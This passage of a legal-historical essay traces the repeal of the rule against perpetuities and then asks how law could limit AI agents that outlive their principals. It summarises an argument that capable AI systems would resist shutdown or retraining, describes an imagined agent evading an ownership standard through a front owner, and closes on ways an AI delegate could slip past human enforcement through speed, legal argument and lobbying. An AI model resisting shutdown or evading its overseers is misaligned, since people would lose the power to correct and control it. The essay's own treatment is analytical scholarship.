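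Raymond Young, a Boston lawyer, foresaw what would follow. He told a House committee in 1984 that the exemption would be "an inducement to generation-skipping", because banks and lawyers would sell it to their clients as a special opportunity (quoted in Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, *Perpetuities or Taxes?*, 2006). Even he assumed that such trusts would last only for the perpetuity period.

The possible tax savings are large. Richard Nenno, who wrote a guide to Delaware trusts, calculated that $1 million growing at 5 per cent a year after income tax would reach about $131.5 million in a century. If a 47 per cent tax fell due every 25 years, only about $10.4 million would be left. A lawyer could still show a client those two figures, even though they assume that nobody spends anything for a hundred years, and the Thellusson and Franklin funds show how badly such forecasts can fail.

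The client would not live to benefit from repeal, and neither would most people the client knew. The traditional rule already let a trust run until Helen's great-grandchildren inherited, so repeal first affects her great-great-grandchildren, who share about 6 per cent of her genes.

### How states came to compete

A settlor can usually choose which state's law governs a trust if the trust has some connection with that state. Helen can stay in New York, name a South Dakota bank as trustee, transfer her shares to it and write into the trust that South Dakota law applies. The bank then earns a fee every year. In 2004, for example, the Northern Trust Company of Chicago charged $28,500 a year to look after $3 million.

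Banks in South Dakota were soon advertising in lawyers' journals that their state had no rule against perpetuities. Delaware repealed its own rule for most trusts in 1995. According to the bill's official summary, Idaho, Wisconsin and South Dakota had "a competitive advantage over Delaware". Eight more states followed between 1997 and 2000, and another nine by the end of 2005. In New Jersey, the bankers' association sponsored the repeal bill, whose stated purpose was to let local banks offer the same trusts as banks elsewhere. Alaska repealed its rule in 1997. That year it also passed a law, conceived by two lawyers and a banker, that let people shelter their own money from creditors in a trust.

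When states competed for corporations a century earlier, the winners collected fees and taxes. But no state charges a fee when someone creates a private trust, and several of the leading states do not tax the income of trusts from elsewhere. Their legislators therefore changed a centuries-old rule for almost no direct revenue, and the money went to trustees and lawyers instead.

### What the bank records show

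Until 2005 the evidence for this competition was anecdotal. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2005), in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds*, tested it with data for 1985 to 2003 from the annual reports that banks and other institutional trustees file with federal regulators. They compared changes in trust assets in states that repealed the rule with changes in states that kept it, allowing for differences in population, income and other trust laws.

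On average, repeal increased a state's reported trust assets by about $6 billion, or 20 per cent. Seventeen states repealed the rule in that period, which implies that roughly $100 billion moved, about a tenth of all the trust money in the reports. The average account grew by about $200,000 but the number of accounts hardly changed, so the new money came mostly from rich clients. In Illinois, which repealed its rule in 1998, the average account rose from $1.4 million to nearly $2.5 million within two years.

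Those averages were well above the tax exemption, so much of the money in these accounts was probably not exempt. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach suggest that wealthy families preferred to keep all their trusts with one institution, which would charge them a lower percentage fee. A bank that attracted a client with a perpetual trust then got the rest of the family's business.

Repeal produced no observable gain in states that taxed the income of out-of-state trusts. Maryland repealed its rule but taxed these trusts, and could not keep up with neighbouring Delaware. Wisconsin repealed its rule decades before Illinois, but for most of the period it taxed out-of-state trusts and Illinois did not. In states that repealed the rule and did not tax these trusts, the estimated gain was between $7.5 billion and $14 billion, depending on how one reads the statistical model. This is persuasive evidence that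 the money came from other states, because local settlors would have less reason to care how a state treated outsiders.

The often-repeated $100 billion figure is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of $11 billion to $200 billion. The records cover only institutions that report to federal regulators, so they miss trusts run by relatives and by many private firms. They also do not distinguish new trusts from old ones that moved. Bank mergers could distort the figures too, since a merged bank might report all its trusts from one state. The researchers found one large merger that could have exaggerated the effect, and excluded the affected years.

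A bigger gap is that state totals don't reveal the terms of individual trusts. We can't tell from them how many of the new trusts were really perpetual, how much tax the government lost, or whether any descendant was stuck with a foolish instruction. The study was designed to measure how strongly trust money responds to the law, not the harm or good that long trusts do.

The $100 billion moved from some states to others, so the country as a whole is no richer. When a New York family moves its trust to Delaware, Delaware's banks gain what New York's banks lose. Supporters of repeal sometimes treat the money as new wealth. *Texas Dynasty Trusts*, a blog post by the software company Estateably, cites such a figure as a reason why keeping the old rule put Texas at a disadvantage.

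### Did anyone want perpetual trusts before 1986?

Schanzenbach and Sitkoff found no sign, in records going back to 1969, that the three states that repealed the rule early attracted settlors without a tax advantage. Those states should have attracted them if settlors had always wanted to control their money for ever. In 1985 the average trust account was $224,000 in Idaho, $228,000 in South Dakota and $257,000 in Wisconsin, against $393,000 nationally.

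The test is weaker than the one for later years. Idaho repealed its rule in 1957 and Wisconsin by 1969, so the records contain no years before the repeals to compare. South Dakota repealed its rule in 1983, two years before regulators changed the data they collected. The researchers could only compare these three states with others. Few settlors before 1986 may also have known that a perpetual trust was available.

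Scotland offers some independent support, because it has never had a rule against perpetuities. When the Law Commission asked Scottish lawyers about their practice in the 1990s, they said most private trusts lasted far less than a century and clients rarely asked for longer ones. They could name only a handful of perpetual private trusts. One, from the eighteenth century, had become impossible to run because nobody could work out who the beneficiaries were.

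Another scholar, Joshua Tate, thinks some settlors do want lasting control. He studied the websites on which American lawyers promote perpetual trusts, and found that they present the trusts as a way to protect money from wasteful descendants as well as from tax. Advertisements show what lawyers think will sell, which is only indirect evidence of what clients want. But trust lawyers have told Sitkoff and Schanzenbach about clients who sought perpetual control for its own sake. The most likely explanation is that the tax created most of the demand, and that a minority of settlors welcomed the control that came with it.

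### From 90 years to 1,000

The 2005 count of 21 states is well out of date. Gislason & Hunter's *500 Year Trusts in Minnesota*, a law firm's note on a 2025 change in the state's law, says that over 30 other states already allowed trusts to last longer than 90 years. The two totals measure slightly different things. For example, Schanzenbach and Sitkoff left out Washington, which allowed 150 years, because a good lawyer could already get almost that long by naming enough young people as measuring lives.

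The table gives the longest period that some states allow for a new trust, with England and Wales for comparison.

| Place | Longest period | Year of change |
|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | No limit | 1983 |
| Delaware | No limit, but 110 years for land | 1995 |
| Washington | 150 years | 2001 |
| Wyoming | 1,000 years, but not for land | 2003 |
| Nevada | 365 years | 2005 |
| England and Wales | 125 years | 2009 |
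| Texas | 300 years | 2021 |
| Florida | 1,000 years | 2022 |
| Minnesota | 500 years | 2025 |
| West Virginia | 1,000 years | 2025 |

A single sentence in *Minnesota Statutes 2025* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2025) raises the state's limit from 90 years to 500 for trusts created on or after 1 August 2025, unless the trust sets a shorter period. Keil (2025) reports in *Updates to Minnesota Trust Law* that the bill had support from both parties and adopted the proposals of a committee of probate and trust lawyers.

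The West Virginia Legislature's *West Virginia Code Chapter 36 Article 1A* uses the same method, replacing 90 years with 1,000 for trusts created on or after 1 July 2025. The governor approved the bill on 25 April, nine weeks after its introduction, according to BillTrack50's *WV HB2711* (2025). A note on the bill, reproduced in LegiPlex's *West Virginia 2025 Regular Session* (2025), describes its purpose as "to repeal the common law rule against perpetuities" by extending the period to 1,000 years, so its drafters evidently saw little difference between a limit that long and no limit.

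They had a point, because a trust created in West Virginia in 2025 may leave its ownership unsettled until 3025. If each descendant has two children and generations are thirty years apart, the settlor would have more than eight billion descendants in the thirty-third generation. The real number would be smaller, since cousins would marry and some lines would die out, but the trustees could easily end up in the same position as the trustees in Scotland.

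Dukeminier and Krier had predicted something like this and blamed the flat 90-year limit in the model law of 1986. They wrote that ninety was "a number and not a principle", so it gave legislators no reason to refuse 150 years, or 360.

Florida set its limit at 360 years in 2001. Adam Hirsch, who taught law there, told Dukeminier that bankers had wanted to abolish the rule and that legislators preferred to keep some limit. At one stage they discussed a limit of a thousand years and a new product called the "Millennial Trust". According to a rumour, they had multiplied 90 by four. Hirsch could not confirm this, but was "quite certain that the number was arrived at arbitrarily". Florida raised the limit to 1,000 years in 2022.

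### Constitutional bans and a federal cap

Several state constitutions forbid perpetuities, and a constitutional ban ought to be harder to get around than a statute. Nevada's legislature passed a law allowing perpetual trusts in 2002, on condition that voters agreed to lift the state's constitutional ban. The voters refused, and three years later the legislature allowed trusts of 365 years instead.

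Nevada could do this because a ban on "perpetuities" does not define how long a perpetuity is. Lawmakers can set a period of several centuries and argue that anything with an end date is not perpetual. North Carolina's constitution contains a similar ban, and in 2010 an appeals court there upheld a law that allowed perpetual trusts. The judges read the ban as applying only to property that nobody can sell, and trustees can usually sell trust property. The Texas constitution provides that perpetuities "shall never be allowed", and Estateably questions whether the state's longer period is valid.

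Congress could have removed the main reason for repeal at any time by limiting the exemption. In January 2005 the staff of its Joint Committee on Taxation proposed denying the exemption to trusts for anyone more remote than the settlor's grandchildren. From 2011 the Obama administration repeatedly proposed ending the exemption 90 years after the trust began, and Senator Bernie Sanders's 2021 bill would have set the limit at 50 years. Congress adopted none of these proposals.

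The staff expected their proposal to raise only $300 million over ten years. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach doubt that anyone had the data for such an estimate. But any ten-year estimate will look small, because most of the tax that a perpetual trust avoids would have come due at the deaths of people who are now young or not yet born. A politician who closed the gap would annoy rich families and their banks immediately, but the revenue would arrive under a later government.

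### Testing the explanations

The usual political explanation is that a few people gained a lot from repeal while the losses were spread thinly. There is good evidence for the large gains. At ordinary rates, the $100 billion that moved would bring trustees perhaps $1 billion a year in fees, and local banks and lawyers openly asked for the new laws. The losers were federal taxpayers, who each lost very little, and descendants who might one day want to escape a trust.

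Arizona and Maryland fit this account less well. They repealed the rule while taxing incoming trusts, and states that did this gained no observable business. They may have acted out of fear of losing existing clients. Arizona's Senate staff described that state's law as "an effort to retain people" who wanted perpetual trusts. Because a bank may lobby for repeal just to keep its clients, states can continue repealing the rule even when there is little new business to attract. The 2005 study found that the yearly benefit of repeal peaked about ten years after a state acted and then declined, as one would expect once more states allowed such trusts.

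A single state found it hard to keep the rule because many assets can be moved. If New York keeps it, a New Yorker with $5 million in shares can avoid it by hiring a trustee elsewhere. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach conclude that in practice the rule now binds only land in the states that keep it, and that for everything else it has become a "mere transaction cost". The treatment of land supports this explanation. A farm in Delaware cannot move to South Dakota, so states had no need to compete for it by offering its owner better terms. Delaware kept a 110-year limit for land when it abolished the limit for shares and cash, and Wyoming left land out of its 1,000-year period.

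Unborn people cannot vote or lobby, but that cannot explain why repeal began when it did, since they had no more say in 1950 than in 1995. It is also unclear what they would have asked for. Helen's great-great-grandchildren might resent her instructions and still be glad to have inherited the money without tax.

The argument about the number 90 explains the form of the new laws better than it explains why states passed them. Florida, Minnesota and West Virginia all started with the model law and changed the number. But Delaware, which began the race, had never adopted that law, and the three states that repealed the rule before 1986 did so before the model law existed. The tax gave people the reason to extend the period, and the loss of the principle made extending it easier.

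England is a useful check on all of these explanations because its limit has stayed at 125 years since Parliament set it, although the conditions they cite exist there too. England replaced a period measured by lives with a fixed number of years, its unborn citizens have no vote, and an English family can move shares as easily as an American one. Neighboring Scotland has no rule against perpetuities, and Ireland abolished its rule in 2009.

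The biggest difference is probably tax. Most new family trusts in Britain face an inheritance tax charge of up to 6 per cent every ten years, so a settlor cannot avoid the tax for centuries by making a trust last longer. The British Parliament also controls both the tax and the English perpetuity period. In the United States, a state legislature can let trusts last longer to benefit local banks, while the federal government loses the tax revenue. One country's experience cannot settle the matter, but it suggests that a limit set at a fixed number of years can last if nobody profits from changing it.

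### Was the rule worth keeping?

A politically weak rule may also be a bad one. Dukeminier and Krier, who regretted the way repeal happened, admitted that the rule might have been "outmoded, unpopular, and unwise" long before 1986. Few people cared enough about such an obscure doctrine to campaign against it. On this view, a bad rule was abolished by luck, because the tax gave rich clients and their banks a reason to seek a repeal that reformers could not have won on their own.

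This argument has some merit. Judges had wanted to keep land on the market, which matters much less when trustees can sell what they hold. The worst fears about control by the dead may also be exaggerated. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach report that the standard forms for perpetual trusts let each generation decide whether to continue the trust or give the property away outright. If Helen uses such a form, her daughter can end the trust at her own death by leaving the money to the grandson without conditions.

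That power resembles the one that holders of entailed land gained in 1472, when judges accepted the common recovery, and Cronan suggests that such earlier remedies could guide the law on perpetual trusts. But the earlier power came from the courts and could not be removed by a clause in the grant, whereas a modern settlor chooses whether to include it. Settlors who leave it out tend to be those who most want control, the people the rule was meant to restrain. The argument that the rule was outmoded is also stronger against its traps for careless lawyers than against having a limit at all, and "wait and see" had already dealt with most of those traps.

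The American Law Institute, which called the movement towards perpetual trusts ill advised, proposed a replacement for the old rule in 2011. It would directly limit how long a trust lasts, which the old rule did only indirectly. A trust would have to end by the death of the last beneficiary no more than two generations younger than the settlor. In Anna's family, the beneficiaries who count would be her child Ben and Ben's children, including any born after she died. If Clara lived to be 100 and outlived any brothers and sisters, the trust would have to end by 2136.

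The Institute's rule restores a reason for the period, since most people know their children and at least hope to know their grandchildren. It also stops a settlor from extending the period by tying it to the lives of a dozen healthy babies from other families. But the Institute can only advise legislatures, and a state that adopted the rule alone would lose trust business to its neighbours, as New York did by keeping the old one.

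Sitkoff and Schanzenbach find it hard to imagine any group that would lobby to bring the old rule back, even if Congress ended the tax advantage. Minnesota and West Virginia applied their longer periods only to new trusts. If a future legislature likewise restored a shorter limit only for new trusts, existing trusts with a thousand-year limit would keep it.

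## What happens when an AI agent outlives the person it acts for?

A trust that may last a thousand years needs a long line of trustees, and so far all trustees have been people or institutions that people run. Suppose Anna used an AI delegate to run the dairy farm in her last years, ordering feed, scheduling the staff and selling the milk. After her death, the delegate could still place the next morning's orders as usual, but its legal position would have changed the moment she died.

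### When the principal dies

The American Law Institute defines an agent as someone who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under their control. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses this definition to analyse AI systems. A dead principal cannot control anyone, and an agent's authority usually ends when the principal dies. Even a power of attorney that survives the loss of mental capacity ends at death. After Anna's death, a person who had been selling her milk as her agent would need new instructions from her executor, who settles her estate.

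An AI system is not a legal person, so it never had authority of its own. The law treats it as something Anna owned or a service she paid for, and her executor can keep it, sell it or close the account. To make the delegate's mandate last, Anna has to give control of the delegate to someone whose authority survives her, most obviously a trustee.

### What a trustee can hand over

Anna could not simply name the system as trustee in place of David. Murphy (2025) explains in *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?* that most American states allow only individuals and certain institutions, such as banks, to serve. Nobody can sue software or hold it liable.

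David could still use the system, and how much he could leave to it depends on where the farm is. In England, the Trustee Act 2000 lets trustees appoint agents for some tasks, but Brown argues in *AI and trusteeship* that the law assumes these agents are legal persons. On this view, David may use AI for record-keeping, monitoring and market analysis, but must make the discretionary decisions himself. The AI's output would not count as the investment advice that the Act requires, because a proper adviser needs a licence.

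Brown is replying to scholars who expect more of AI, such as Anselmo Reyes, who thinks it could become an acceptable trustee, cheaper and more consistent than a person, with human "protectors" to assist it. Brown answers partly that trustees need human judgement, and cites a 1987 case about a hotel company valued at about £3 million. A man entitled to 46/80ths of the shares asked for them, but they would have given him control of the company, which made them worth more than 46/80ths of the total. The trustees therefore had to sell all the shares and divide the money.

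Brown considers such judgements beyond current AI, which seems doubtful, since the extra value of a controlling stake is a standard point in valuing companies. Responsibility is the better argument. If David's decision loses money, Clara can sue him, and he cannot escape liability by blaming the software.

American law is probably more permissive about investments. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law that most states have adopted, lets trustees delegate investment to an "agent" without defining the word. In *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine*, Palkowski thinks an AI system could probably qualify. David would have to choose the system carefully, set limits on what it may do, and review its work regularly. Palkowski notes that David would find it harder to show he had chosen carefully if nobody could explain how the system reached its decisions.

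Under either approach, David or his successor can replace the system whenever it performs badly. A settlor who wants lasting control will try to remove that choice.

In one approach Murphy describes, Anna trains a system before she dies on her emails, texts, journals and answers to hypothetical questions, so that it can predict what she would have decided. He gives the example of the newspaper owner Joseph Pulitzer, who told his family to preserve *The World*. When the paper began losing money after his death, the trustees and courts had to guess what he would have wanted. A trained system could at least provide an informed guess.

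Murphy suggests making a limited liability company (LLC) the trustee. A human would manage the company under a contract, its operating agreement, that requires the manager to follow the system's directions. He presents the manager as a safeguard against the system's errors. But a manager who must follow the system's directions cannot correct its errors, and letting the manager refuse would create the kind of independent trustee that Anna was trying to avoid. Murphy also describes milder versions in which the system only advises human trustees or shares decisions with them.

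Another route is a directed trust, in which an outside director makes some decisions and the trustee carries them out. FFI Practitioner's *The Fiduciary Vacuum* reports that 47 states allow these trusts. In many of them the director does not have to owe the beneficiaries a trustee's duties, and the trustee is excused for following the director's instructions. If a director simply repeated what Anna's system recommended, Clara might have nobody to sue over a bad decision.

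Taxes may discourage some of these schemes. Murphy warns that if a settlor keeps too much control through the system, the trust's assets could count as part of the settlor's taxable estate. Since tax savings created most of the demand for perpetual trusts, that risk could deter more clients than objections to control by the dead.

### Laws against AI personhood

Several American states are writing into statute the existing position that AI is not a legal person. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Idaho denied AI legal personhood in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 to 2 in March 2026, and five other states had bills pending in June. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, September 2026) describes another bill, which would also stop people from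 using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability.

*Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, land, bodies of water and astronomical objects. This prevents a Utah court from treating Anna's system as a trustee, but does not obviously prevent a human trustee from following the system's advice.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, one of the pending bills, goes further. It would void any appointment of an AI system as a company's director, officer or manager, and bar AI from owning property. Any assets associated with a system would belong to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". That person is probably Anna while she is alive and using the system herself. After her death, the developer who built it and the trustee who operates it might both qualify, and the bill does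 not rank them. Murphy's LLC would probably comply with the ban on AI managers, because on paper its manager is human.

None of these laws and bills has an expiry date. Tony Rost, who wrote the Regulatory Review essay, proposes that they lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a major scientific finding about AI trigger a review. He worries that legislators are settling a question about consciousness on which the science may change. But another reason to deny AI systems personhood is to keep a living person or an institution answerable for what the systems do. That reason would remain even if researchers found that some systems were conscious.

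### Catanzaro's algorithmic dead hands

Catanzaro (2024) argues in *Algorithmic Dead Hands* that AI makes the loosening of old limits on control by the dead much more dangerous. Companies now collect so much personal data that, combined with large language models, it could give people far more control over property and heirs after death than a written will allows. When states weakened or abolished the rule against perpetuities, they did not anticipate "technologically embodied intentionality persisting beyond death".

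Catanzaro expects the result to be a "Necrocracy", in which nobody can sell inherited property, wealth is extremely concentrated, and machines indifferent to the living decide who gets land and money. He therefore urges lawmakers to reconsider the reforms, and defends both the strict old rule and other restrictions on the dead hand.

The diagnosis is partly right. A system that can apply Anna's wishes to events she never imagined removes one of the main reasons old instructions fail, which weakens the objection that settlors cannot foresee the future. Ben and Clara could be better off with the system than with the will's fixed order to keep cows, though they would still have no say in its decisions.

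The proposed remedy fits less well. Suppose Anna's original will, valid under the traditional rule, also tells David to follow the system's advice on running the farm. Like her order to keep cows, this clause concerns how the farm is run, not who will own it, so the rule does not apply. The clause ends when Clara takes the land, because the trust ends then. If Anna had left the farm to a charity instead, the system could advise the charity's trustees forever without breaking the rule.

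The rule would matter more if David had to follow the system's choice of which descendants receive money. Nobody's share vests until someone chooses it, so under the traditional rule the power to choose would be invalid if it could still be used after the perpetuity period. Dynasty trusts often give trustees this kind of choice. Restoring the rule would stop an AI system from choosing among a family's descendants for centuries, but not from managing a charity or a business for just as long.

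Courts might restore some limits without new legislation by enforcing state constitutional bans on perpetuities. According to *Unconstitutional Perpetual Trusts*, nine states have such a ban, including five whose statutes purport to allow perpetual trusts.

*Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* (Crawford, 2026) proposes limits that apply more directly to a different arrangement, a trust set up to keep an AI system running. Suppose Anna leaves £200,000 to maintain the AI companion she talked to every evening. Traditionally a trust needed beneficiaries who could enforce it, and Crawford argues that this requirement existed so that somebody would watch the trustee. The law now makes exceptions for pets and frozen human remains, and Crawford thinks it would most likely also allow a trust to maintain an AI companion forever.

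Crawford would keep such trusts but limit how long they last and how much money they can hold, and would impose stricter duties and more oversight on trustees. English law already limits how long a trust to maintain a gravestone can last, and that kind of trust also has no human beneficiary. The case for a limit seems stronger for an AI companion because, unlike a gravestone, it uses electricity and can ask its users for money.

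### Instructions for an agent that starts work at death

Two papers from August 2026 describe imagined agents that need no trustee. Both are speculative design, which means building a realistic object from an imagined future to see what problems it raises. Neither presents a system that people can use today.

*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) invites people to write wills for AI agents that would act for them after their death. Visitors to a website tell an automated interviewer what their agent may say, spend and refuse to do, and how long it may act. They can return to revise their answers and test the agent in a simulation. The project does not activate any of the agents.

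In the imagined system, an agent's authority begins at death, when an ordinary agent's authority would end. Once witnesses have confirmed the death, nobody can change the will. The agent receives its money and starts work. It can be stopped only by a method the dead person chose in advance, such as a joint decision by descendants, a court's confirmation or a community vote. The agent spends no more than its money earns, so the fund can last indefinitely. American foundations face roughly the opposite rule, because they must spend a minimum amount.

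Hu and Long report four preliminary observations:

- One participant wanted the agent to maintain their social media photos forever and retouch the bad ones: "I don't want to look worse dead than I did alive."
- A participant from a Chinese tradition of ancestor worship wanted the agent to bless the grandchildren at the yearly grave-sweeping festival. The grandchildren could send it money as an offering, which it would spend on its own upkeep.
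- Some Buddhist participants wanted their agents to keep giving to others through all their future lives, although their tradition teaches people to let go.
- Christian participants tended to let an agent speak about them but not as them. One asked whether an agent could go on atoning for wrongs they had committed.

These are early impressions from an unfinished study, and several are based on one person's remarks. The researchers also recruited participants by religion and presented the project as a service, which may have encouraged people to think of uses for it. So the observations don't show how common such wishes are, but they suggest that some people would use a lasting agent for small personal tasks. Even these could burden relatives who did not want to hear from the agent.

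The ancestor's allowance also matters because later generations can't stop an agent with its own endowment by withholding money. If the agent depended on gifts, each generation could end it by ceasing to pay. Turgot preferred voluntary subscriptions to endowments because donors could stop paying them.

Hu and Long are uneasy about their own design. They recall that Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts. *The Trial* survives because Brod refused, whereas a perfectly obedient agent would have burned it. They also point out that an agent whose money is released when someone dies gives others a reason to fake or cause that death.

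### End it, free it or inherit it

Some agents might outlive their owners by accident. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine an agent that earns its own income and keeps trading after its owner dies, with nobody left to correct it. They compare it to a feral animal, which keeps the abilities it had under human care but has no owner to answer for the damage it does.

Their paper considers three responses. The simplest is to end the agent, but they assume it runs on infrastructure with no off switch. Freeing the agent would leave it active with nobody responsible for it. They therefore choose inheritance, and draft a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. If the heir does not claim the agent, a community votes on a new owner. If the vote fails, the agent passes to a publicly governed pool, much as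 land without an heir once returned to the lord.

The authors then test their own rule by attacking it. In the last round, an agent meets all the paperwork requirements by naming a human owner who is only a front for the agent. They also leave open whether an heir may refuse an agent, and how much of the first owner's purpose would survive several generations of heirs. The standard would bind only agents whose makers chose to follow it.

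The choice is easier than the paper suggests when somebody can still switch the agent off, because the executor can do it. If the agent is useful, inheritance has an advantage, since each new owner could give it new instructions. That would limit the first owner's control to a lifetime while letting the agent continue for as long as anyone wanted it. But the standard sets no final date, and an heir could meet it without ever looking at the agent.

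Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, reaches a similar conclusion through existing property law. He imagines an automated newsletter that keeps collecting subscriptions after its ownership records are lost. If nobody pays tax on its income, it can undercut newsletters whose owners do. If someone can trace the software to its creator, Fagan would usually treat the creator as the owner. If nobody can, and the software runs on a large cloud provider's computers, he would let the first person who lawfully takes control of it become the owner. If the software is worth too little to motivate anyone to do so, a government or charity would pay a bounty.

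Edward I's mortmain statute also rewarded whoever acted first by letting a lord keep land he took back from a monastery. Fagan's rule applies when the owner cannot be found, however long the software has been running, so it does not limit an agent that still has a nominal owner.

### Companies with no members

An AI system that cannot own property might still control a company that does. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law may already allow this without a human in charge. In outline, Anna would form an LLC and write an operating agreement that makes the company act on the system's decisions. She would then transfer the farm to the company and resign as its only member. The LLC would legally own the land, and the system would direct the LLC.

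Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, summarises the argument as relying on the fact that the rules for forming an LLC do not explicitly require a human to be involved. However, a uniform act on which many states have based their laws dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. The scheme therefore works only where an operating agreement can override that rule, or where the state has no such rule. If it did work, the company could last as long as a monastery, but it would lack the living members who kept Blackstone's twenty scholars one legal person by choosing their successors.

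Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, replied that such companies would help people evade responsibility and hide illegal activity, and would weaken democratic control. He wanted states to stop algorithms from forming them without adequate human oversight. Brensing thinks later disclosure rules, which make companies name the people who ultimately own or control them, have partly met these concerns. That answer is now weaker for the United States, where the Treasury exempted companies formed in the country from its disclosure rule in 2025.

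A ban on AI personhood might not close the gap either, because the legal person is the company, not the AI. Ohio's proposed ban on AI managers addresses the problem more directly, but a company could try to avoid it by appointing a human manager with no real discretion. The simplest safeguard is probably the 90-day rule, as long as no operating agreement can override it.

### Property rights for AI

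*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein, argues that the law should openly give property rights to some AI systems, namely those that are at least as capable as people and have goals somewhat different from ours. At present such a system would belong to a company, which would have good reason to switch it off or retrain it. The system would expect this and resist. Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other first, although both would be better off if they kept the peace.

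They argue that a right not to be switched off would not solve the problem, because the system could not trust people to keep honouring it. Instead, they would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Each trade would leave both sides slightly better off, and the prospect of many more trades would make peace worth more than attack. A system with property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter it.

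This package of rights has no expiry date, and adding one could undermine the argument for it. If both sides know which round of trade will be the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in that round. Each can then expect the other to attack, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round. A term that either side expects to renew would do less damage than a final date.

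Permanent rights, however, would bring back the problem of accumulation. Salib and Goldstein note that corporations already have these rights. But a corporation usually has shareholders who want dividends and can vote to close it, while an AI system might save everything it earned and never die. If Anna's delegate had such rights, it could eventually buy the farm for itself. Her wishes might matter very little, and Clara could face an owner with no heirs and no reason to sell.

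### AI inside companies that people control

Brensing proposes a more cautious arrangement with two layers of companies. AI systems would act through operating companies, each limited to a stated purpose, and people would control the holding companies above them. An operating company could own assets, make contracts and appear in court. The holding company would bear ultimate liability and could withdraw the arrangement. A pilot using limited companies in the European Union is under development.

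If Anna's delegate ran the farm this way, Ben and Clara could control the holding company after her death and change the farm's purpose or close it. Much of the objection to memberless companies would then not apply, because living people would still be responsible.

Brensing calls the structure a "permanent organizational form" and relies on people's power to reverse it rather than on a fixed term. That power depends on who inherits the holding company. If Anna left its shares to a perpetual trust and ordered the trustees never to interfere, her family would be no freer than under the original will.

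## Who can enforce a limit against a powerful AI delegate?

People who control a company can shut down the AI delegate inside it, but only if one of them acts. Suppose Anna's delegate has a mandate to run the farm until 1 January 2050, and on 2 January it orders feed as usual. The end date won't stop it, so someone has to notice the order and then cut off the delegate's access to the farm's bank account or ask a court to do so.

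The older limits also depended on people to enforce them. A monastery that took land without a licence kept it until a lord or the king seized it. The Duke of Norfolk kept Greystoke after his right to it had ended, and his brother Charles spent years in court getting it back.

Expiring charters came closest to enforcing themselves. The First Bank of the United States closed without being forced to when its charter ran out in 1811. But the expiry date worked because other people would have stopped treating it as a bank. It needed the courts to collect its loans, and without a charter it could no longer have sued in its own name.

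### Five conditions for enforcement

An enforcer is a living person or body able and willing to make a limit take effect. The cases in the legal record suggest five conditions:

- **Notice.** Someone must find out about the breach. William Tochet could not act until he discovered that a lease at Appleby disguised a permanent transfer.
- **Gain.** That person must be better off for acting. A lord who enforced the 1279 statute got a farm, whereas a taxpayer who opposed perpetual trusts would have saved almost nothing.
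- **Standing.** The law must let that person act, either in court or, as with a medieval lord, by simply taking possession.
- **Force.** The enforcer must be able to overcome resistance, usually with the help of a court and ultimately the police.
- **Independence.** The enforcer must not rely on the party it is supposed to limit. The Second Bank lent money to congressmen while it was asking Congress for a new charter.

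The table applies these conditions to five traditional enforcers.

| Enforcer | Notice | Gain | Standing | Force | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heirs | Good, if they know the terms | High, if they get the property | Only if the law gives them a claim | Through a court | Weak, if the trust pays their income |
| Feudal lords | Good, except for disguised transfers | High | Strong, but only for a limited time | Could enter the land | None where the monastery was itself the lord |
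| Legislatures | Good when a charter expires, otherwise patchy | Better terms, or votes | Strong, unless the charter binds them | Strong | Open to lobbying |
| Attorneys general | Often rely on complaints | Little, apart from publicity | Strong for charities | Through a court | Fairly good, but often elected |
| Tax authorities | Good, from yearly returns | Revenue for the state, not for the officials | Only over tax | Strong | Fairly good, but lawmakers can change the tax |

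No enforcer does well on all five. The heir of someone who died within a year of giving land to a charity probably came closest, because the 1736 Act voided the gift and the heir got the land. The 1279 statute instead relied on several enforcers in turn.

A rough calculation shows why that helps. Suppose each condition holds four times out of five, independently of the others. All five then hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). With three enforcers that succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one can act is about 70 per cent. But if all three are funded by the party they are supposed to limit, they will probably fail together, and the extra two add very little.

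### How a delegate could weaken them

An AI delegate could make enforcement harder without breaking the law, because its speed alone makes breaches difficult to notice. Kolt argues that monitoring and enforcement may not work well on agents that operate at unprecedented speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret. If Ben checks the farm's accounts once a month, the delegate could sign thousands of small contracts between checks, each unremarkable.

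An AI delegate's speed also weakens the courts' power over it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) complain in *Law at the Speed of AI* that courts answer legal questions about AI agents slowly and after the event, if they answer them at all. The Greystoke dispute took years, but the land was still there when it ended. A delegate managing a portfolio could sell and reinvest everything many times during a lawsuit that long.

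Monasteries hired the best lawyers they could get, and a delegate could itself be better at legal argument than the people trying to stop it. It could also draft another objection for almost nothing, while Ben pays his solicitor by the hour. For example, it might argue that running the farm until 2050 includes collecting debts due in 2055. A delegate built to carry out Anna's wishes would have reason to make every such argument, and a judge might accept some of them.

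Lobbying can remove the limit itself. Banks helped persuade American states to repeal the rule against perpetuities, and companies that operate delegates would have a similar reason to oppose fixed terms. They could hire lobbyists and have the delegates write the briefings.

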